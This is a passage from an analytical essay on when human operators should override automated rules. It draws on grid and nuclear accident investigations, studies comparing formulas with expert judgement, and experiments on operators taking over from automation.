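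The operators could have connected the remaining shunt reactors, but had to switch them by hand, and each decision took time. pv magazine adds that the operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that shunt reactors could not replace the continuous voltage control that certain generators were required to provide. The panel found that several large conventional generators fell short of what the rules required.

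There is no obvious point in this sequence at which better judgement in the control room would have saved the grid. The voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts by 12:32, and the collapse was over in less than 90 seconds. The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, renewable plants that respond to the voltage itself, and emergency systems that can handle fast changes in voltage. Each would replace a slow human action or a poor rule with a better rule.

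### Was the Iberian blackout unforeseen?

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first recorded blackout on the continental grid to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting amid rising voltage. El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports that Joan Groizard, Spain's secretary of state for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry that nobody had imagined poor voltage control could cause a total blackout.

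But the parts of the problem were familiar. Slides from Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group (EPRG, 2026) say the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected". According to Power Magazine, the panel found the causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, took almost five years to approve a rule letting renewable plants control voltage. Groizard blamed the delay on companies' objections but admitted that nobody had treated the rule as urgent.

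The causes of this emergency were therefore much less novel than its course. Engineers knew that the fixed ratio was a poor way to control voltage, but they had not worked out that, combined with thin margins and early protection trips, it could black out two countries. This failure of foresight was narrower than premise 1 usually suggests, and a large programme of computer simulations might have revealed the danger.

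### Three Mile Island: operators who turned off the cooling

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its main feedwater. The protection system shut the reactor down within seconds. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser had opened, as it should, but then failed to close, and water and steam escaped from the reactor circuit. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only whether the electrical signal holding the valve open was on. When the light went out, operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

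About two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for emergency pumps to start automatically and force water into the reactor circuit, which was the right response. A couple of minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and cut the other to a small fraction of its capacity.

They did this because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and their training had stressed that they must never let it fill completely, or "go solid". Without the pressuriser's cushion of steam, a small change in temperature can raise the pressure sharply enough to damage pipes. The rule is based on the assumption that a high level in the pressuriser means the whole circuit has plenty of water. This is usually true, but not when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser and steam pushes water up into it, as in the relief-valve scenario that Roth and colleagues gave their crews.

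The operators also had evidence against their interpretation, because a circuit with too much water should not have had such low pressure. They did not resolve the contradiction for more than two hours, until somebody closed the block valve after a newly arrived supervisor reviewed the readings. By then the fuel was badly damaged, and about half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded in 1979 that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

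In this accident, experienced people would have done better to follow a simple rule based on one measurement. The crew had time, working pumps and no fire or flood to deal with. Of these accidents, this one is the strongest evidence against premise 4, the claim that experienced people can work out a good response.

The same kind of valve had already stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the leak after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was at such low power that it was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned in memos early in 1978 that crews needed clear instructions not to cut back the water in this situation. The warning had not reached the crew at Three Mile Island when their valve stuck.

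Days after the accident, the NRC told plants with reactors of this design to keep emergency injection running until specific conditions held. One option was to stop after at least twenty minutes if the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. This test checks the important thing, whether the water around the fuel is likely to boil. The NRC wrote this fixed rule to stop operators from using the kind of judgement the crew had used.

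### Chernobyl and the two INSAG reports

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 is the best-known example of operators disabling safety systems. They were testing whether a turbine slowing down after a shutdown could briefly power the pumps. Before the test they disconnected the emergency core cooling and blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. The reactor's power had dropped almost to zero during preparations. By withdrawing most of the control rods, they had raised it to about 200 megawatts of heat, but the test plan specified at least 700.

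In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which is made up of experts who advise the IAEA, published a report, INSAG-1, that relied on what Soviet officials had told it. INSAG-1 put most of the blame on violations by the operators. INSAG revised this view in a second report, INSAG-7, in 1992, after Soviet specialists had released more information about the reactor's design.

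The reactor had two dangerous features. First, if more of its cooling water turned to steam, its power tended to rise, which produced more steam. Second, the control rods had graphite sections attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move in, the graphite first displaced water from the bottom of the core. Because graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, the rods could increase the power in the lower core for a few seconds instead of reducing it. Specialists had observed this effect at another reactor in 1983, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl.

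At 1:23:40 the Chernobyl operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods started to move in, the power surged and the reactor was destroyed within seconds. INSAG-7 concluded that the effect of the rods may have been decisive, which would mean that the shutdown system helped set off the explosion.

INSAG-7 also found that several actions described in 1986 as violations had not broken the operating rules, or had made little difference. Disconnecting the emergency cooling did not affect how the accident developed. The written rules did not forbid running at such low power, although the test plan called for more. The blocked shutdown signal would have driven in the same rods, so leaving it connected might not have saved the reactor.

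The operators did break one important rule, which required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. They had only about eight. But nobody had told them that the shutdown system could become dangerous below that limit. They understood the limit mainly as a way to keep power even across the core, and the control room had no continuous display of the figure.

INSAG-7 still criticised the operators for departing from the test plan and continuing in a state they did not understand, but it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Chernobyl is therefore weaker evidence than people often suppose that operators should never override protection systems, and it more strongly supports the conclusion that people cannot judge when a rule matters if nobody has explained its purpose.

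### Operators who erred by following rules

In several of these accidents, an investigator could blame either the rule or the person for the same action. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode an automatic system to follow a rule from their training. At Fukushima Daiichi, the crew turned off the emergency condensers to stay within a written limit on cooling. The Spanish and French grid operators raised the voltage by following their agreed protocol.

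The fixed rules were also human judgements, made earlier by engineers who chose how far the zone 3 relays should reach and what the condenser circuit should do without power. Those engineers had more time than a crew in an emergency, but they did not know what situation the equipment would face. The people in the control room were dealing with the actual situation, but they had little time, had poor instruments, or did not know what the rule was meant to protect.

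For this reason, counting accidents caused by "automation" against those caused by "human error" is of little use. It is better to ask whether anyone could have noticed in time that a rule no longer served its purpose. No operator could have overruled a relay in Ohio within two seconds or stopped the Iberian cascade in its last 80 seconds. At Three Mile Island the crew had two hours and still did not notice. The successful improvisations also took place in emergencies that lasted long enough for people to think, so any advantage of human judgement will mostly appear in slow emergencies, and even there it is unreliable.

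A defender of human judgement could fairly reply that the crew at Three Mile Island failed because their training had taught them a rule instead of an understanding of the plant. The industry changed its training partly for that reason. But this reply limits the case for human judgement to people who have the right understanding, and an organisation may not discover that its crews lack it until an accident.

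### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about events that ended badly and occasionally about dramatic rescues, but rarely about upsets that automatic equipment ended in a few seconds. When the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio shut itself down during the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gave the shutdown a few lines because the plant had worked as designed. On an ordinary day, a shutdown like that might be recorded only in a database.

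An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that plants have 10,000 upsets, that the written rule fits 9,900 of them, and that crews sometimes override it:

| | Crew follows the rule | Crew overrides the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fits | 9,700 events, no accidents | 200 events, 20 accidents |
| Rule does not fit | 50 events, 20 accidents | 50 events, 5 accidents |

Overriding the rule only adds risk when the rule fits, but when it does not fit, following it leads to an accident 40 per cent of the time and overriding it only 10 per cent. Nobody can work out these rates from the accident reports, because the reports leave out the 9,955 events that did not become accidents. Someone who reads only the reports finds 25 accidents after an override and 20 after following the rule, and may conclude that overriding is slightly more dangerous. With other numbers, the reports could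 just as easily make overriding look safer than it is.

Hindsight distorts the reports too. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who did not. An investigator who knows that the relief valve was open will find the clues obvious. Similarly, the figure of 1,500 megawatts for Ohio came from detailed modelling after the event. An operator who had disconnected that much load at four o'clock, and so prevented the blackout, would have had to explain a large power cut with no apparent cause.

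Investigators also depend on evidence from organisations that their findings could harm. INSAG-1 was misleading for six years because its main source had reasons to protect the reactor's design. Modern Power Systems reported that the panel investigating the Iberian blackout had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. The panel's 49 members included one from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, although experts from two unaffected grid operators led it.

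The parties have since drawn opposite conclusions. Red Eléctrica (2026) said the panel had found no failing on its part that could have caused the blackout, while pv magazine took the same report to divide responsibility among the grid operator, the generators and the regulations. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the big power companies' association blames Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few conventional plants that day and ignoring earlier warnings. According to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026), the regulator has opened proceedings for very serious infringements against Iberdrola, one other firm and Red Eléctrica's parent company. None of this establishes who caused the blackout, and the panel declined to assign liability.

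Accident reports are still good evidence of mechanisms. The relay's formula, the fail-safe circuit and the misleading water level show how a rule or a person can go wrong, and engineers can check each with calculations or tests. The panel recommended that grid operators examine every unexpected generator trip during normal operation, so that they find wrong settings before a large accident exposes them. This would also begin to fill the gap in the statistics. A similar record of operators' overrides would be harder to compile, because an unnecessary override that does only slight harm may set off no alarm and leave nothing to investigate.

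## Studies of people who override formulas

Control rooms lack a full record of overrides, but researchers have compiled such records for other kinds of work. In these studies, a formula makes a prediction about a person, and a professional can disagree with it. The records include needless overrides that did little harm, so researchers can tell from them how often overriding helps.

### The broken leg

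The standard example of a justified override comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who published it in 1954. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly make his weekly visit to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however accurate it has been.

The formula leaves out broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one, so a statistician could not have estimated the effect. The observer doesn't need data to know what a broken leg does to a person. The claim that people handle what rules omit has the same form. The rule is right about ordinary cases, something rare has happened, and a person can see that it has happened and that it matters.

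But the example is unusually easy. The fracture is certain, and the only alternative to the formula's answer is that the man stays away from the cinema. An operator who suspects a faulty level gauge may be wrong, and even if she is right, she still has to choose among several possible actions.

### Formulas against professionals

Meehl's 1954 book also reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with professionals, mostly clinical psychologists. Both predicted outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information that the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

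William Grove and colleagues (2000) later analysed 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formula did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The usual summary, that formulas beat experts, holds for slightly under half of them. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate in the most stringent sample.

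Much of the difference comes from inconsistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then fitted a formula to predict each clinician's judgements. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighted the scores the same way every time.

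Most of these studies compare a formula with a person working alone, but in the broken-leg case the observer sees the formula's prediction and decides whether to depart from it. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes a study of this situation. A formula for detecting progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83 per cent of new cases, while experienced clinicians with the same test results were right in 58 per cent. When experienced clinicians also saw the formula's answer, they were right in 75 per cent. Seeing the answer helped them, but they would have done better still by always accepting it. Dawes and his colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions.

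Laboratory work on legal decisions has found the same pattern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone.

### Overrides in courts and child protection

The most detailed field evidence comes from bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what happened when these judges overrode an algorithm that recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges were supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low.

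Comparing the judges with the algorithm is difficult because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it, and because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the results of judges who released more people to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

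On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin. Angelova and colleagues reported the 90 per cent figure again when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the work in 2025. *Man and machine* treats the successful overrides as only suggestive evidence because the sample was 62 judges, of whom about six beat the algorithm.

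The judges who were good at overriding the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the rest. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm used, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

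This counts against premise 4, which relies on experience. Some people add something the formula lacks, but in this court experience did not predict who they were. A plant that wanted to give its best operators more freedom to override would need another way to identify them.

People do better in a case that resembles a faulty gauge. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline whose staff used an algorithm to help decide which calls to investigate. A glitch caused the algorithm to show some wrong risk scores, and the staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They heard each allegation themselves, so they had evidence that did not come from the algorithm. A control-room crew may have no such evidence if the faulty gauge is its only way to see the water level.

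A formula can be useful without replacing judgement. *Better Together* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, found that access to an algorithm could improve decisions even though the workers did not follow it mechanically. People can also defer to an algorithm too much. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research in which people relied on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and on their own insight when the algorithm was better.

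### How much a missed exception has to cost

Most of these studies count errors without weighting them by severity. Suppose a rule is wrong in 1 case out of 100. A person catches 80 per cent of these exceptions but also overrides the rule in 5 per cent of the ordinary cases. In 100 cases, the person makes an average of 1 × 0.80 = 0.8 right overrides and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 wrong ones.

The rule alone would make one error per 100 cases. With the person in charge there are 5.15, made up of the 4.95 needless overrides and the 0.2 exceptions that the person misses. On a count of errors the person looks about five times worse than the rule. But if M is the cost of missing an exception and N is the cost of a needless override, overriding pays when

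0.8 × M > 4.95 × N

which means that M must be more than about 6.2 times N. This threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Share of cases that are exceptions | Exceptions caught | Ordinary cases overridden | Right overrides per 10,000 cases | Wrong overrides per 10,000 cases | M must exceed N by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 6.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 1.2 |
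| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 500 | 62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 2 | about 500 | 250 |

The calculation also assumes that a correct override prevents all the harm. This holds in the cinema example, where noticing the broken leg is enough to correct the prediction. But an operator can be right that the procedure does not fit and still choose an action that fails. If her alternative works only half the time, the threshold in the first row doubles to about 12.

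Industrial emergencies can easily meet these conditions. If a needless shutdown costs a million dollars in lost production and a missed exception costs a billion, M is 1,000 times N, and overriding is the better choice in every row of the table. Shutting down a reactor on an operator's suspicion can therefore be worthwhile even if most of that operator's suspicions are wrong.

This holds only for overrides that move the plant towards safety. The override at Three Mile Island did the opposite by cutting back the emergency cooling. When a needless override can cause the same accident as a missed exception, M is about equal to N, and overriding has no net benefit in any row. The arithmetic therefore supports letting operators start a shutdown whenever they are worried, but making it hard for them to turn off protection that has already started. Some cases fall in between. Feed and bleed protects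 the core but contaminates a building, and disconnecting customers protects a grid by causing a smaller blackout.

### Kahneman and Klein's conditions

People with better intuition catch more real exceptions and see fewer false ones. Kahneman and Klein agreed about when to trust expert intuition, though they had expected to disagree about it. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein, who devised the recognition-primed model, had mostly studied successes.

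The first condition is a regular environment, in which the available cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, whereas public information is almost useless for predicting a share's price. The second is enough opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant had a serious infection before the blood tests were positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases, identified the cues and wrote a training programme for new nurses. In Collins's terms, much of the nurses' knowledge was relational.

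Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease. Control room operators face a milder version of this problem. An operator who shuts a plant down early never finds out whether it would have recovered on its own, so she may count every needless shutdown as a success.

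A power plant meets the first condition well, because water at a given pressure always boils at the same temperature. A broken gauge weakens it, because the reading no longer reflects the state of the plant. The second condition mostly fails for emergencies, because operators get years of feedback on normal running and minor faults, but many never face a serious accident. Simulators help by giving them practice and quick feedback, but only on faults that somebody has programmed.

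Kahneman and Klein illustrate missing practice with firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding in some unexpected way. The firefighters may be excellent, but they have had no chance to learn how that building behaves. Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that it covers some of a professional's tasks and not others. Experts may not notice where their expertise ends, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a sound one. When an event is new to two shift supervisors, the confident one is therefore little safer to follow than the doubtful one.

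They make an exception for recognising that a situation is abnormal, a skill that an operator can learn from the normal plant, where practice is plentiful. Five of the simulator crews that Roth and colleagues studied showed this skill when the containment readings did not fit an ordinary leak. The conditions therefore give more reason to trust an operator who reports that the plant is not behaving as the procedure assumes than one who feels sure what is wrong with it.

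Formulas also work less well for rare events. Kahneman and Klein say that a good prediction formula needs both a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A novel emergency provides neither. This weakness affects formulas fitted to past cases more than protection limits based on physics, because an engineer can calculate the boiling point of water, for example, without any record of past accidents.

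### Predicting people and controlling a plant

The studies of clinicians and judges apply only partly to control rooms. Grove and colleagues excluded predictions about things other than people, such as the weather. Human behaviour is hard to predict, and formulas have the greatest advantage where cues are weak, because they use weak cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein found no study in that literature in which clinicians missed a strong, reliable cue that the formula used. A plant offers many strong cues, so operators may be at less of a disadvantage than psychologists. Routine plant protection is very predictable, though, and Kahneman and Klein think automation also outperforms people in such environments, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

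The information differs as well. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which people try to improve a statistical forecast using information the model left out. They used correct tips and rumours well and quickly identified false ones, but they used additional numbers poorly, especially when the relationship was nonlinear. Most of what a crew sees is numbers, many related in complicated ways. A telephone call from a worker who smells burning is closer to the kind of information people handle well.

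The largest difference between clinical prediction and plant operation is that a clinician predicts once, usually without affecting the outcome, while an operator makes a series of decisions. The operator can watch how the plant responds and act again, so they may be able to correct a wrong override. But each action also changes the readings that the next decision depends on, and an operator who misreads the response can make things steadily worse. Studies that score one prediction at a time cannot measure either effect.

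In *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (2026), people decided whether trains could pass during repeated episodes of a subway flood, and the researchers compared them with a program that learned from past episodes. In episodes 4 to 6, people's predictions became more accurate than the program's, and their decisions agreed with its recommendations up to 63 per cent of the time. After the number of trapped trains rose sharply in episode 7, people began to refuse passage even when the program rated it safe, while the program added the result to its data like any other.

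The paper calls this reaction irrational, which may be too harsh. The program's rating does not prove that the tunnel was safe, and someone who has just trapped a train may reasonably decide that she had underestimated how bad that is. Still, her caution resembles the weaker judges' reaction to a violent crime by another judge's defendant. In a plant, an operator's threshold for overriding may therefore depend on the last emergency she saw as well as the current one.

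## Experiments on taking over from automation

The clinicians and judges who overrode formulas did the job themselves every working day, but an operator in a highly automated plant mostly watches equipment do the job and takes over when something has gone wrong. Premise 5, that the people on duty will be in a position to use their judgement, therefore depends on what long periods of watching do to them.

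### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can increase the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support. Those tasks include handling emergencies that no one foresaw.

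An experienced operator can move a flow from one level to another with few adjustments, and the process settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. If the readings then swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last action.

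Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing in the last half hour. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over from automation at once doesn't have that time.

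These losses matter most at takeover, when the process is probably already abnormal and the operator needs more skill than usual. Automation can also hide a developing fault. If the water supply to a steam generator develops a slowly growing leak, the level controller opens the feed valve a little further each hour and the level stays steady. The level starts to fall only when the valve is fully open and no spare capacity is left.

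Operators cannot realistically solve this by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but alarms can fail, as they did in Ohio in 2003, and someone then has to notice. An operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person.

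Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own for the paper. But others could test her argument's prediction that people who have been watching automation will cope worse when it fails than people who have been in control.

### From students to a meta-analysis

Endsley, an engineer who studies awareness in control tasks, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty understanding its state. In 1995 she and Esin Kiris asked participants to make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices. The five arrangements ranged from no help to full automation with the person only watching. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

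After the automation failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They had noticed the information about as well but understood it less. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber that complicated this explanation. People controlling a simulated process recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions. But when the automation had been choosing between options, they were more aware of the situation.

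In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. They counted the degree as higher when a machine does more of a given kind of work, or when it moves on from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

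| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if automation had no effect. Wickens calls the pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. By this measure, a display that diagnoses a burst tube is safer than a program that decides to isolate the steam generator.

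The benefit in normal operation is clear, but the evidence of harm is weaker. Only nine of the experiments contributed to the figure for performance after a failure. The researchers also tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. This is defensible, but testing for effects in both directions would double the p-values to about 0.06 for failures and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual limit of 0.05. A rank correlation also records the direction of an effect but not its size, so a delay of ten seconds counts as much as one of ten minutes.

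### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that these results apply to power plants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no reliable effect.

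The main experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) examined what happened as a computer took over more of the work of carrying out procedures. Eight licensed crews each worked in a full-scale simulator at Halden under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. While the crews were testing the plant's pressure-relief system, a relief valve failed to close. More automation did not measurably worsen the crews' handling of the fault or change their workload, and it increased their situation awareness.

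*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes three other nuclear studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for out-of-the-loop events using test scores, recordings, interviews and the judgement of a process expert, who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They classed 17 cases as probably out of the loop and 127 as in the loop. After experts examined the 17 in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

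In a 2002 experiment at the French company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how participants handled failures, or on their awareness or workload. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures.

The remaining study raised doubts about the idea of a degree of automation. In 1998, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the sorting by counting how many controllers, interlocks and automatic programs were active and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. A plant has hundreds of devices, each with its own level of automation, so it lacks the single clear level that a laboratory task can have.

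Railway signalling provides some support from outside the nuclear industry. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., compared three levels of automation and found that workload fell as automation rose, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But these were disruptions to the trains, which differ from failures of the automation.

### The dispute over tasks, samples and measures

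Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the Halden experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The effect concerns people who lose their automated help or get bad advice from it. In the experiment the valve failed while the computerised procedures continued to work, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

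This objection is sound for cases where the automation breaks down. In many novel emergencies, however, the automation is intact and the plant behaves in a way its designers did not foresee. The Halden result is relevant to these emergencies because crews who had handed over more of a procedure were not measurably worse at handling a fault in the plant. But the crews may have come to expect the fault, since every scenario involved a relief valve that failed to close.

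The two sides also disagree about awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning's questionnaire tested whether operators knew which measurements were important in the situation. Wickens and colleagues replied that knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. That difference was crucial at Three Mile Island, where everyone in the control room knew what a relief valve was for but the operators didn't realize that one was stuck open. The increase in awareness is therefore weak evidence that automation kept the crews better informed.

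Operators at Halden reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance had not changed. Their view is reasonable, since people can feel detached and still respond in time, but the feeling may also be an early sign of a problem that the performance measures were too coarse to detect.

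Wickens and colleagues suspected that eight crews were too few, and a standard calculation supports them. With eight crews, the chance of detecting a difference between two of the conditions reaches 80 per cent only when the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. If that standard deviation were one minute, the experiment would miss an average delay of 45 seconds more often than not. The results therefore make a very large loss of performance unlikely, but there could still have been a moderate loss. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off.

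Larger samples of licensed operators are hard to get. The NRC has run three large control-room experiments to develop methods for using novices instead, but its simplified simulator limits the novices to routine skills and applying rules. Such experiments can include more participants, but they don't test how people reason when no rule fits.

Neither side's experiments test Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skill over years of monitoring. A simulator session can only measure how well people keep track of a process for an hour or two. The Halden crews had also built their skills in plants with ordinary automation. Their results are good evidence that more automation need not immediately put a practised crew out of the loop, but they do not show how a crew would perform if it had only ever worked with the higher level of automation.

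### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

The evidence on practice is better in aviation, because airline pilots repeatedly train for the same emergencies and rely heavily on automation between training sessions. In 2013 Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three events that every pilot has to practise: a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each event as training normally presents it, and again in less predictable circumstances.

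In the familiar version, the pilots responded appropriately and much like one another, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. They had practised the response many times but had little practice in recognising when to use it, which in Klein's model of expert decisions means they lacked enough experience with the cues.

The experiment did not compare different amounts of automation, so it does not show that automation caused the problem. But it does make premise 5 harder to defend, because surprise alone disrupted trained professionals even in known emergencies with known remedies. In a novel emergency, the cause is also unfamiliar. Crews in simulator studies mostly avoid this surprise because they expect trouble.

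Another study by Casner and colleagues, published in 2014, tested 16 airline pilots on flying without their usual automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. By contrast, *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), published by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, had concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills. If the 2014 results carry over to control rooms, operators are most likely to lose the thinking skills that the argument for human judgement depends on.

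### How better automation can weaken the human reserve

If people learn from handling problems, their judgement when automation reaches its limits depends on how many problems the automation has left them to handle. The usual argument assumes instead that this judgement is fixed and always available. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

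Better automation can still make a plant safer, even if the crew loses skill. Suppose a plant has 100 upsets in ten years. The automation handles 90, and the crew recovers from 80 per cent of the other ten, so two end badly. New automation then handles 92, but the crew has less practice and recovers from only 70 per cent of the remaining eight, so 2.4 end badly. If the new automation handles 99, at most one can end badly, even if the crew has lost all its skill. In this invented example, where every bad outcome is equally serious, the plant becomes less safe when a small improvement in automation greatly reduces the crew's practice.

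A crew's success rate can also fall without the crew becoming less skilled. New automation usually takes over the easier cases first, leaving the crew with cases that are harder on average. A crew with the same ability as before could go from recovering 80 per cent of its cases to 50 per cent.

A trial may show that today's operators handle certain faults better than an AI system does. If a plant then gives most of the work to the AI system and keeps the operators in reserve, the trial no longer shows how well they would handle those faults. The plant would need to test them again after several years in that role.

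### Ways to keep operators in practice

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by NRC staff, reviews work since 1983 on dividing tasks between people and machines. The review narrowed 8,729 records to 123 sources, 111 of which discussed how to keep people in the loop. It mostly counts the remedies the sources recommend instead of comparing how large their effects were.

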